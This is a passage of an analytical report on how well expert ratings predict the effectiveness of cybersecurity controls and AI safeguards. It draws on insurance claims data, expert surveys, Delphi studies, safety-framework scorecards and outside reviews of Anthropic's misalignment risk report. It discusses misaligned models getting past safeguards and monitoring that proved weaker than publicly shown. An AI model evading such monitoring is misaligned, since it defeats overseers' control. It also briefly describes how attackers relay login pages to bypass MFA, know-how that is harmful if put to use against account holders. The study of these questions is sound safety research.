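| Opening email attachments in isolation first | 75% | 1.56 | 8.4% | 13% |

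The figure for hardening depends on the 4% of companies that lacked it. In a sample of 1,000 companies, that would be 40, of which about 18 had an event. With so few companies, the ratio could easily have been near 4 or 7, and Marsh McLennan gives no margin of error. Hardening came first again in the 2025 update, so its top ranking seems more reliable than the exact ratio.

Hardening has the highest ratio, but wider management of administrator privileges would prevent more events. If the controls caused the differences in event rates, the overall rate would fall from 9.6% to 8.1% if the remaining 4% of companies adopted hardening. It would fall to 4.3% if every company managed administrator privileges, more than three times the reduction. An adviser to a company with neither control should start with hardening, while a regulator interested in total harm would probably start with administrator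 privileges.

But the controls may not have caused all of the difference. Companies that aimed to fix high-severity flaws within a week had a ratio of 2.19, while those that aimed to fix the more serious critical flaws that quickly had a ratio of only 1.57. Fixing less serious flaws quickly should not protect a company more than fixing critical ones quickly. More likely, the quarter of companies that aim to fix even the less serious flaws within a week are also well run in other ways, and the ratio partly reflects that.

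An organisation's size can predict its security problems better than its defences do. Woods and Seymour reviewed a study of web hosting providers in which the number of IP addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse. Dozens of security indicators explained another 3%.

None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and 11 came from industry. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with the insurer Coalition, whose claims report is one of the studies. They argue that they would expect commercial bias to favour products, whereas the evidence mostly favours configuration and maintenance that companies can do themselves. This argument gives some reassurance about the order of the top two, but less about any particular number.

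### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. In a Microsoft study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, MFA cut the risk of account compromise by 99%. But of the 11 controls that Marsh McLennan tested, MFA had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims, with a ratio of 1.44 compared with 5.58 for hardening.

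The results for the individual MFA questions were even odder. The ratio was 1.25 for requiring MFA for remote access, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. Taken literally, a ratio of 0.85 means that companies protecting their administrator accounts with MFA had 18% more events. The ratio of 1.44 comes from comparing companies that answered yes to all three questions with those that had not implemented these controls.

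*Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2025) also reports almost no correlation between MFA and breaches (−0.01). Among the login controls it examined, single sign-on, which gives a user one login for many services, was most strongly linked to fewer breaches. The experts in the study by Redmiles and colleagues thought single sign-on would cut a user's risk by only 10%.

The two results may differ partly because MFA can prevent only events that start with a stolen or guessed login. If such logins cause 31% of all events and MFA stops 99% of them, total events fall by about 31%, which gives the ratio of 1.44. The 31% share is chosen to make the numbers fit, but the example shows that both results could be right. An expert could call MFA "highly effective" against stolen passwords and only modestly effective against insurance claims.

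Woods and Seymour suggest that uneven rollout of MFA is another cause. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, and each account with only a password has a 0.2% chance of compromise in a year. The chance of at least one compromise is about 86% without MFA and 2% with MFA on every account. If 100 accounts don't have MFA, the chance is about 20%. If attackers aim all their attempts at those 100 accounts, the chance rises back to about 86%, even though 90% of accounts have MFA.

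The companies in the claims data may also face better attackers. In a Google study, MFA through a user's device stopped 94% of phishing-based attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. *No MFA, No Policy* (Herzenstein, 2026) describes how attackers get past some kinds of MFA by relaying the genuine login page to the victim, waiting for the victim to enter the code, and stealing the login cookie. Phishing-resistant MFA, which is tied to the website's real address, stops this, but phone codes don't. Herzenstein's employer sells phishing-resistant MFA, but Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) also links it to a 9% lower chance of a breach than other MFA.

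Confounding could make MFA look either better or worse in the claims data than it is. Among ransomware victims in one study, 69% of those with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the companies with MFA were probably better prepared in general. That should make MFA look better than it is, which makes the low ratio harder to explain. Confounding could explain the low ratio only if the companies that adopted MFA were at greater risk to begin with. Financial firms, for example, invest heavily in security and attract more attacks.

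Companies also give insurers wrong answers about their defences. Herzenstein describes how International Control Services told the insurer Travelers that it used MFA for administrator access, when MFA protected only the firewall. A ransomware attack came through an administrator account, and the two sides agreed in 2022 to treat the policy as void from the start.

Even a moderate number of wrong answers would hide much of MFA's benefit. Suppose MFA cuts the chance of a claim from 12% to 4%, a ratio of 3. If 30% of the companies that answer "yes" don't have it where it matters, the claim rate in the "yes" group is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 12% = 6.4%, and the observed ratio drops to about 1.9. Insurers can't easily correct for this, because most have a limited view of their clients' internal security (Pain and Romanosky, 2026, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*).

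MFA again ranked low in Marsh's 2025 data. *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (Risk & Insurance, 2025) notes that 90% to 100% of companies reported having it by then. When few companies lack a control, its ratio becomes less certain but not necessarily smaller. In the 2023 report, 96% of companies had hardening, yet it had the highest ratio of any control. Herzenstein is therefore wrong to argue that a control nearly everyone has must end up with a ratio close to 1.

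The existing data can't show how much each explanation contributes. The arithmetic is the simplest explanation because it doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake, but it can't explain the ratios below 1, which probably come from confounding, wrong answers or chance.

### Having a control and using it well

Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. In the ransomware study, for example, companies with backups were no less likely to pay the ransom than companies without them. But companies that were able to recover paid 65% of the time, compared with 84% for the rest. A backup is useful only if it is recent, the attacker can't reach it and someone knows how to restore it.

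The same problem affects ratings. One practitioner in the study by Axon and colleagues complained that companies record logs but nobody looks at them. Axon and colleagues suspect that practitioners called every control effective because they were rating an ideal version that companies rarely deploy. If they are right, a rating of "effective" describes a control's design rather than how well it will work when the buyer's own staff run it.

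In Marsh's 2025 data, each additional 25 percentage points of a company's computers covered by endpoint detection (software that watches for suspicious activity) was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. A company with full coverage would therefore be about 27% less likely to have a breach (1 − 0.9³) than one with a quarter of its computers covered, although both would answer "yes" if an insurer asked whether they had the software.

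Training people to recognise phishing emails shows a similar pattern. Training and phishing tests ranked fourth in Marsh's 2025 list. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) found that realistic and up-to-date exercises were more strongly linked to good outcomes than frequent sessions. It also found that relying on CVSS scores alone was one of the weaker ways to manage updates.

These are still correlations and may not be causal. Marsh also found that companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, although the rehearsals mostly concern what to do afterwards. Marsh thinks rehearsals encourage other good habits, but it's also possible that companies with good habits are more likely to hold rehearsals. The same could be true of good training.

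Security training is easier to test properly than most controls, because an employer can train a randomly chosen half of its staff and then send everyone the same fake phishing emails. This would show whether training reduces clicks, but not whether it reduces breaches. If training cuts the share of staff who click from 10% to 5%, an attacker who emails 200 people will still almost certainly get at least one click.

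### How a paper exercise reaches 98.5%

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that sets out basic security controls, and companies need it for some government contracts. In a 2019 study that Woods and Seymour discuss, researchers invented four companies and their networks, then picked 200 real software flaws at random. Of the 137 flaws that could have affected the companies, the Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly mitigated 135 (98.5%).

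The 98.5% figure is not the share of attacks that Cyber Essentials stops, because it includes partial mitigation and assumes that companies install updates promptly. In Marsh McLennan's 2023 data, only 53% of companies even aimed to fix critical flaws within a week.

Random sampling is an even bigger problem, because attackers don't choose flaws at random. They use only about 5% of known flaws, which would be about seven of the 137. If those seven included the two that the controls missed, the controls would cover five of the seven, or 71%. If attackers then used those two for half of their attacks, the same controls would cover only 50% of attacks.

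*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) starts from 45 reconstructed incidents, which is better than starting from a random list of flaws because the incidents reflect what attackers chose to do. Nine involved ransomware, where backups can help an organisation recover. But it is easier to say in hindsight that a control could have helped than to show that it would have. Pain and Romanosky cite a similar estimate from the Identity Theft Resource Center that simple measures such as MFA could have prevented over 94% of data breaches in 2024, but insurance claims data suggest a much smaller benefit from MFA.

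Mathematical models have the same problem if their inputs are opinions. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection* (2024) converts an analyst's "low", "medium" and "high" into an effectiveness of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022) uses a similar scale and states that the values reflect "the opinions of the analysts". If an attacker has to get past three independent controls rated "high", the calculated remaining risk is 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the original. If all three are really "medium", it is 12.5%. A one-step error in each rating, which is common in the CVSS experiments, therefore changes the remaining risk by a factor of about 16.

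### Experts and claims side by side

No published study seems to compare experts' ratings of a list of controls with outcomes for the same controls. Marsh McLennan's 2023 report comes closest. It says that the three controls most insurers asked about were endpoint detection, MFA and privileged access management. In Marsh McLennan's own claims data, hardening had the highest ratio, although it was not among those three. The related questions on privileges and endpoint security ranked second and third, and MFA ranked last.

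The practitioners' ratings from Axon and colleagues also allow a rough comparison with the claims. The practitioners gave these ratings in the summer of 2019, more than a year before the period the claims cover. Seven of the controls they rated each more or less match one of Marsh McLennan's questions.

| Control | Called it effective | Called it ineffective | Claims ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator privileges | 28 | 0 | 2.92 |
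| Secure hosts (hardening) | 27 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Vulnerability assessment (fixing high-severity flaws) | 24 | 2 | 2.19 |
| Web and email defence | 21 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Log monitoring | 20 | 1 | 2.19 |
| Skills and training | 19 | 1 | 1.76 |
| Malware defences (endpoint security) | 18 | 2 | 2.23 |

The median ratings were almost all "effective", so they hardly show which controls are better. The number of experts who called each control effective is more useful. The two controls that the most experts called effective also have the two highest ratios, and across all seven controls the rank correlation between that number and the ratio is about 0.47. With so few controls and such loose matches, this could easily be chance, but it suggests that a group of experts may know more than its median rating conveys.

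A better comparison is becoming harder to make for MFA. Herzenstein reports that in August 2026 British brokers described insurers as refusing most companies without it. The refusals may be sensible, since the account-level evidence is strong. But they leave few insured companies without MFA, and those few are likely to be unusual, so claims data will become less useful for showing whether the insurers are right. A large company could still learn more by introducing a new form of MFA in randomly chosen departments first and comparing how many accounts attackers take over there and in the other departments.

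## Surveys, panels and outside reviews of AI safeguards

Direct evidence on expert ratings of AI safeguards comes mostly from comparing experts with each other, because nobody has a record like the one insurers use to check whether companies with a given defence made fewer claims. This evidence is more limited than the evidence from computer security, and much of it concerns broad measures such as audits rather than a particular filter or monitor.

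### Seventy-six experts on 27 measures

In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed experts and found broad support for many safety practices. But the questions were about what developers should do, and an expert can support a practice because it is cheap or fair without expecting it to prevent much harm.

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts directly about the effectiveness of 27 measures. They approached 303 experts, and 76 completed the survey. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure "would effectively reduce" four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as chemical or biological weapons, and harmful discrimination. The five main answers ran from "strongly disagree"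 to "strongly agree", and experts could also choose "I don't know" or "not feasible".

The table gives the share who agreed for each of the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend most. One column shows agreement for the risk where it was lowest, and the other for the risk where it was highest.

| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
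| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Third-party audit before release | 62% | 87% |
| Risk committees and similar governance structures | 59% | 79% |
| Risk thresholds that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

Uuk and colleagues list incident reporting, risk assessments and third-party audits as the measures with more than 60% agreement on all four risks. By their own figures, whistleblower protection and outside assessment of testing also exceed 60% on all four.

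Filtering is the only safeguard in the table that acts on a model's inputs and outputs. It has the widest range, which an average over the four risks would have hidden. The experts' comments suggest that the range is wide because many thought filters could catch requests about weapons or malware, which are fairly easy to define, but doubted that they could catch discrimination or threats to democracy.

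The percentages combine "somewhat agree" with "strongly agree". An 80% figure could mean that 80% strongly agree and the rest are neutral, or that 80% somewhat agree and the rest strongly disagree. The paper's charts show the full split, but the headline figures and recommendations don't use it.

Even the full split of answers would not show how much each measure reduces risk, because the scale measures only how convinced the experts are. An expert who is certain that audits cut a risk by 5% could choose "strongly agree", while one who thinks they probably cut it by 60% might choose "somewhat agree".

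The experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. If everyone had picked ten of the 27 at random, each measure would have been chosen by about 37% of the experts. Almost two thirds chose third-party audits, which is well above chance. But Uuk and colleagues' cut-off for a frequently chosen measure was 40%, only slightly above chance.

Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts considered every measure technically feasible. This figure seems to include everyone who didn't tick "not feasible", even those who answered "I don't know". Identity checks on customers got the most "not feasible" answers (9%), followed by unlearning (8%), an immature technique for removing knowledge from a trained model. Banks have checked identities for decades, so these experts may have been thinking of models that anyone can download, where there is no customer to check.

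### Who answered, and what they assumed

Only about 6 of the 52 industry experts on the list (12%) completed the survey, compared with 27% of the academics and 29% of those at non-profits. People who build safeguards are likely to know the most about how they fail in practice, so low industry participation matters more here than it would in a general opinion poll. Three of the paper's authors, including the first, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, and they found some participants through professional networks.

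The instructions probably raised the ratings too. Uuk and colleagues asked experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it properly and that a capable regulator oversaw it. Axon and colleagues only suspected that their security practitioners were rating ideal versions of controls, whereas Uuk and colleagues asked for such ratings. Several participants objected that everything depended on these "ifs", and Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may have overestimated the measures' practical effect. Participants also asked for specific scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen, because they found it hard to judge a measure without knowing who the attacker was.

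An earlier survey by the same team used a scale that is easier to interpret. Before a workshop in June 2024, 15 people rated how effective 37 measures would be over the next five years. No measure was rated "extremely effective" by a majority. The second-highest-rated measure was having a significant share of employees work on safety instead of capabilities, but it did not make the list of eight in the main survey. The wording and the participants were different, so comparing the two surveys is not a proper test of reliability. Still, a policymaker who relied on the first list would have had different priorities after switching to the second a few months later.

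### How much mitigation experts expect to help

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, comes closest to giving an estimate of size. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

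The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad.

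Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for four of the risks, with the percentage reduction calculated from the published figures.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Reduction |
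|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Experts therefore expected a realistic set of measures to prevent about half of AI catastrophes. Even with those measures, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five of them more than 10%.

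Saeri and colleagues also report that average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. This can be a large effect, because each step on the scale represents a roughly hundredfold increase in financial loss, or more. Almost all of the expected loss comes from the top level, so the change in the probability of catastrophe is a better measure of the effect.

These results are compatible with the high agreement in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. If eight measures worked independently and each cut a risk by 8%, about 51% of the risk would remain (0.92⁸). An expert could therefore agree that all eight reduce the risk and still expect about half of it to remain.

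But the Delphi study doesn't show which measures would achieve this, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask. They kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" brief to avoid steering people's answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. If one expert expects a 20% reduction and another 70%, they may disagree about how well filters work, or one may be imagining voluntary guidelines and the other a licensing law.

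The size of the reduction is also less informative than it looks, because the same people rated both scenarios, and someone who has just given a figure without mitigations will naturally give a lower one with them. Average severity fell by a similar amount for all 24 risks, although cost-effective measures would presumably work much better against some than others. Some experts may have just lowered each estimate a little. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the larger falls occurred partly because those risks had higher starting estimates, which left more room to come down.

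### The spread behind the averages

The study's published intervals are easy to misread. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval around the average of 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of the experts' answers, which must have been much wider. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk answered, their spread follows approximately from the width of the interval:

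standard error ≈ (26.4 − 16.9) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 2.42

standard deviation ≈ 2.42 × √120 ≈ 26.5 percentage points

A standard deviation larger than the average means the answers were very lopsided. For example, the figures would fit a group in which three quarters of the experts said 6% and a quarter said 68%. Almost nobody in such a group would hold the average view. Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe.

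MIT's *Severity Rankings*, a web page for exploring the results, lets readers see how the experts distributed probability over the five levels. It describes its default bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", but the experts didn't choose a single level. A bar at 21.5% means that they gave catastrophe an average probability of 21.5%.

The paper's results don't include how far the estimates moved between rounds, which makes the final figures harder to interpret. If experts began far apart and converged, they may have learned from each other's reasons or just shifted towards the group's view. If they hardly moved, that may partly be because the survey filled in their previous answers, so keeping an estimate took no effort. The experts also read AI-generated summaries of each other's comments, and any slant in a summary would have reached everyone who relied on it. The team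 has made its data public, so other researchers may be able to calculate how much the estimates changed.

### Grading what developers promise

People who grade AI companies usually work from documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

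These scores rate written commitments. A criterion gets 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 25% if it is partly addressed with few details, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Stelling and colleagues state that they assess the presence of commitments, not their quality. A developer could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high for any model to cross, or for promising an outside audit even if it hired an incompetent auditor.

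A high score therefore can't count as an effectiveness rating, although people may well read it as one. Stelling and colleagues come close to doing so when they suggest that moving from the median to 54% could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", which nobody has tested. They also note, as a reason for caution, that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card.

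The scores are more useful for showing how little companies commit to measuring in their frameworks. One of the four groups of criteria covers how much risk a company will accept and which measurable indicators would show that its safeguards are working. A company that combined every developer's best practice in this area would have scored only 39%, the lowest such score among the four groups.

Four researchers did the scoring, but not independently. One drafted the scores for three of the four groups of criteria, and another drafted those for the fourth. The other two then checked everything, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". This probably caught many mistakes, but it left no independent second set of scores from which to calculate reliability. The team did publish more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, which is more than most graders offer and allows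 a critic to dispute any individual score.

Small gaps in the ranking mean little. In the middle of the scale, the available scores are 25%, 50% and 75%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one score by one step would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes would be enough to put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, but not to lift Cohere to the top. The paper includes a disclosure that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

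Other graders rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators in six domains, also rates DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm might occur and how the company will monitor released models, while the other two scorecards also cover areas such as safety research and model cards.

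That is a good explanation, and it means the three rankings measure different things, so we can't infer much from their disagreement about whether any of the graders is unreliable. Testing that would require two teams to apply the same criteria to the same documents separately. For an index graded by a panel, it would help to publish each panellist's grades, because an average of C can come from a panel that agrees on C or from one split between A and F.

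### Three psychiatrists rate the same answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of how reliably experts rate chatbot responses in mental health, where chatbots need to respond safely to users who may be suicidal or delusional. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users and gave each to four language models, producing 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists first spent a 90-minute session practising and discussing their differences. They then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using written descriptions of each score.

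The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight measures. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist was highest for active listening, at 0.295. It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm, 0.161 for its likelihood and 0.087 for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explains its limits. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the ratings of about 16 psychiatrists would give a reliability of 0.75 for the likelihood of harm.

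The correlations may have been low partly because the responses were similar, since all four models were widely used and most of their answers may have been reasonably safe. More varied responses would probably have raised the correlations but would not have removed the large differences in how strictly the psychiatrists scored.

Those differences were clearest for boundaries, where Rater A's average was 3.8 and Rater C's was 2.1. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Rater A gave a 4 (96%), but this adds little because Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all the responses. About 157 of the 170 would have received a 2 even if the two sets of ratings had been unrelated.

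The interviews explain the gap better. Rater C gave high scores only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few responses did. Rater A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Each rater applied their standard consistently across hundreds of responses, and both standards are defensible.

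Jafari and colleagues also cite Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, which was −0.203 for boundaries. They take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. This seems wrong, because the intraclass correlation for the same ratings is slightly above zero, which can happen only if, on average, the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together. Alpha was negative because it also counts consistent differences between lenient and strict raters as disagreement.

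There is a similar problem with the paper's claim that Rater C saw the chatbots as both less helpful and more harmful. Rater C gave the highest scores on the two harm factors, and the results section treats a high score as meaning more harm. But the paper's description of the method says that 5 is the best score on every factor, which would mean that Rater C saw the least harm. Until this is cleared up, the evidence for a coherent philosophy behind all of Rater C's scores is weaker than the evidence about boundaries.

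The psychiatrists disagreed more where mistakes would be most serious. Their scores differed from their average by about 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for those that risked punishing behaviour related to attention-deficit disorder. They disagreed about as much over responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations as over those on suicide. The gap is modest, but developers can't assume that experts will agree more when the stakes are higher.

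Jafari and colleagues conclude that better instructions can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because it reflects different values. For boundaries, that is only partly true. The three would presumably agree almost every time on whether a response states that it comes from an AI, since that is a factual question. Whether a chatbot should say so in every response is a question of values, but a developer or regulator could settle it before the rating starts. CVSS 4.0 did something similar when it specified that visiting an infected page counts as passive user interaction.

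The study's reported results include no repeat ratings, so they can't show how stable the standards are over time. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, participants changed 43% of their severity bands after nine months. Rater C's rule about boundaries is simple enough that it might well stay the same for nine months, but a judgement about the likelihood of harm might not.

### Agreeing on "low" for different reasons

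Outside reviewers have also begun to check developers' own ratings. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

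This is closer to a disagreement about the safeguards, even though a table of agreement would count it as a match because both raters said "low". To see why this matters, suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is dangerously misaligned and gets past the safeguards.

| | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimate | 50% | 1% | 20% | 0.1% |
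| Reviewer's estimate | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |

The developer and the reviewer agree exactly on the risk. If the developer then trains a new model that is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe, and nothing else changes, the developer's estimate rises to 0.2% and the reviewer's to 10%. Agreement that depends on limited capabilities lasts only while capabilities stay limited, and they change faster than any other part of the argument.

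The two judgements were not independent either. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they started from Anthropic's evidence and its way of dividing up the problem. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed during publication. Reviewers who depend on a developer for evidence and permission to publish may be inclined to agree with it, so their criticisms of Anthropic's report are more credible than their agreement with it.

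Access to unpublished evidence affected the rating of at least one safeguard. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, the reviewers believed that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally expert reviewer who had read only the public version would probably have rated the monitoring higher. The NVD's analysts and the companies that issue CVEs likewise sometimes disagree because only one side has seen a working attack.

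METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. Anthropic had updated its threshold for such automation since its previous risk report.

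The disagreement about the threshold may matter more in practice than the agreement about the risk. Thresholds exist to prompt action before the risk becomes high, so two raters who both say "low" could still disagree about whether to start strengthening the safeguards.

Two reviews of one developer's report are too few to estimate how often qualified raters agree, and both come from the same organisation. An informative test would have two outside teams with the same access write down their ratings and reasons before seeing each other's or the developer's.

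### What perceived effectiveness is good for

Expert opinions about safeguards are still useful when nobody has measured results, and doubts can be more informative than approval. Uuk and colleagues asked experts to imagine every measure working under ideal conditions, so their approval may not carry over to the real world. But an expert who doubts a measure even under those conditions has probably found a problem with the measure itself. For example, several experts doubted unlearning because users might restore the removed knowledge by training the model further, which better regulation wouldn't prevent.

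The experts' reasons can also be more useful than their scores, because a reason can give a developer a specific claim to check and a rating of "somewhat disagree" does not. In the workshop survey, one participant dismissed bans on abusive users, commenting that it is "too easy to open new accounts". A developer can check that by counting how many banned users return.

The surveys are much less useful for choosing between popular measures. With 76 respondents, a figure of 80% has a margin of error of about nine points, even in a random sample. Third-party audits (62% to 87%) and outside assessments of testing (63% to 83%) are therefore too close to rank. A regulator that could require only one of them would also need to know how much harm each prevents, which none of the experts had to estimate.

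## What the security record predicts for ratings of AI safeguards

Security researchers have given many analysts the same flaws to score, brought some of them back months later, and compared ratings with what attackers did. No published study seems to have done all of this for AI safeguards. Until one does, the security record is the best basis for predicting the result. It supports five predictions:

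- Experts will agree that most safeguards help, but not on how much each one helps or which help most.
- The same expert will often rate the same safeguard differently a few months later.
- Agreement will be worst where a term is undefined or raters have to guess at the context.
- Labels such as "strong" or "low risk" will be weak predictors of how often attackers get through.
- How well a developer implements a safeguard will matter more than whether it has one.

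People who rate AI safeguards do a similar job to security analysts, on similar scales, so they will probably make similar mistakes. These predictions rest on that analogy, which supports their direction better than their size. For example, Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that analysts argue about, so people rating AI safeguards may disagree more or less than those analysts did.

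### Where the analogy is weak

The biggest difference, which favours AI raters, is that AI safeguards are easier to test. A developer can send the same 10,000 harmful requests to a chatbot with its filter on and then off, and compare the results the next morning, but an insurer cannot rerun a year to see how many breaches a client would have had without multi-factor authentication. Raters of such a filter can therefore look up its measured effect and learn from their mistakes, whereas security experts mostly had to guess how well a measure worked.

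Testing has limits, though. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in a million gets past a filter, a tester would need to make about three million attempts without a success. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of attack the tester had tried. Some safeguards, such as whistleblower policies, cannot be tested with repeated attacks at all.

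Most of the other differences make AI safeguards harder to rate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They point out that even near misses are poorly documented, so an expert who badly overrates a safeguard against catastrophe may never find out. Workshop participants added that useful estimates require both deep knowledge of a field such as biology and enough understanding of AI, and that few people have both.

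AI safeguards also change quickly. Bengio and colleagues write that the effectiveness of these safeguards varies across time and applications. A flaw in one version of a program stays the same until someone patches it, but the model behind an AI safeguard can change without the rater noticing. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested AI models that check the actions of other AI systems. In 50 of 112 batches, one of the checkers was a different version from the one Yang requested.

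The effect of self-rating is harder to judge. Software vendors also score flaws in their own products, and their scores seem to be only slightly lower than the NVD's. But a vendor gains little from a slightly lower score, while an AI developer's judgment that its safeguards are "sufficient" can decide whether its most valuable product goes on sale. Outsiders also rarely see all the evidence. After Jurkovic and colleagues saw unpublished examples, they had a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

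The predictions are most likely to fail for filters and monitors that testers attack often and that target harms common enough to count. They should hold at least as well as they did in security for governance measures and safeguards against rare catastrophes, because raters get even less feedback on these than security analysts get on their work.

### Agreement without an order

It's safer for an expert to approve a precaution than to dismiss it, because people rarely notice when a precaution is useless, but an expert who dismissed one that would have prevented a disaster looks careless. Ranking precautions takes more knowledge than approving them, because the expert has to estimate how much harm each one prevents. This would explain why the experts recruited by Redmiles and colleagues put 118 pieces of advice in their top five, and why the practitioners surveyed by Axon and colleagues gave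 nearly every control the same median rating.

The same incentives apply to AI safeguards, and the first half of the prediction looks right. Most of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues agreed that each of their eight recommended measures would work, but this is weak confirmation because the survey came before the prediction. The second half is still open because neither Uuk and colleagues nor Saeri and colleagues asked how much each measure would reduce risk.

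Shared test results could prove the second half wrong. If experts can all see that one filter let through 2% of attacks and another 20%, they will probably rank the two filters the same way. Experts may also find it easier to agree on the order than on the amounts. Suppose one expert thinks three safeguards cut a risk by 60%, 40% and 20%, and another says 15%, 10% and 5%. They differ by a factor of four on every safeguard but would spend a limited budget the same way. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, which can give very different estimates of damage but still lead to the same choice of best intervention.

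To test the prediction, organisers could give 15 experts the same evidence on 20 safeguards, specify the attacker, harm and baseline, and ask for the percentage reduction in risk. They should then set aside the safeguards that most experts consider useless, because those are easy to tell from the rest. The remaining safeguards would have to perform very differently in attack tests, since low agreement about near-identical safeguards would be weak evidence for the prediction. If the intraclass correlation for a single expert was still above 0.75, which Koo and Li call "good", the prediction would be wrong.

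### Raters who change their minds

When CVSS users rated the same vulnerabilities again after nine months, they changed 43% of their severity bands. Mell and colleagues found that one of the system's maintainers was also inconsistent. This is probably because the descriptions leave out details, so raters have to imagine them and may imagine different ones the next time.

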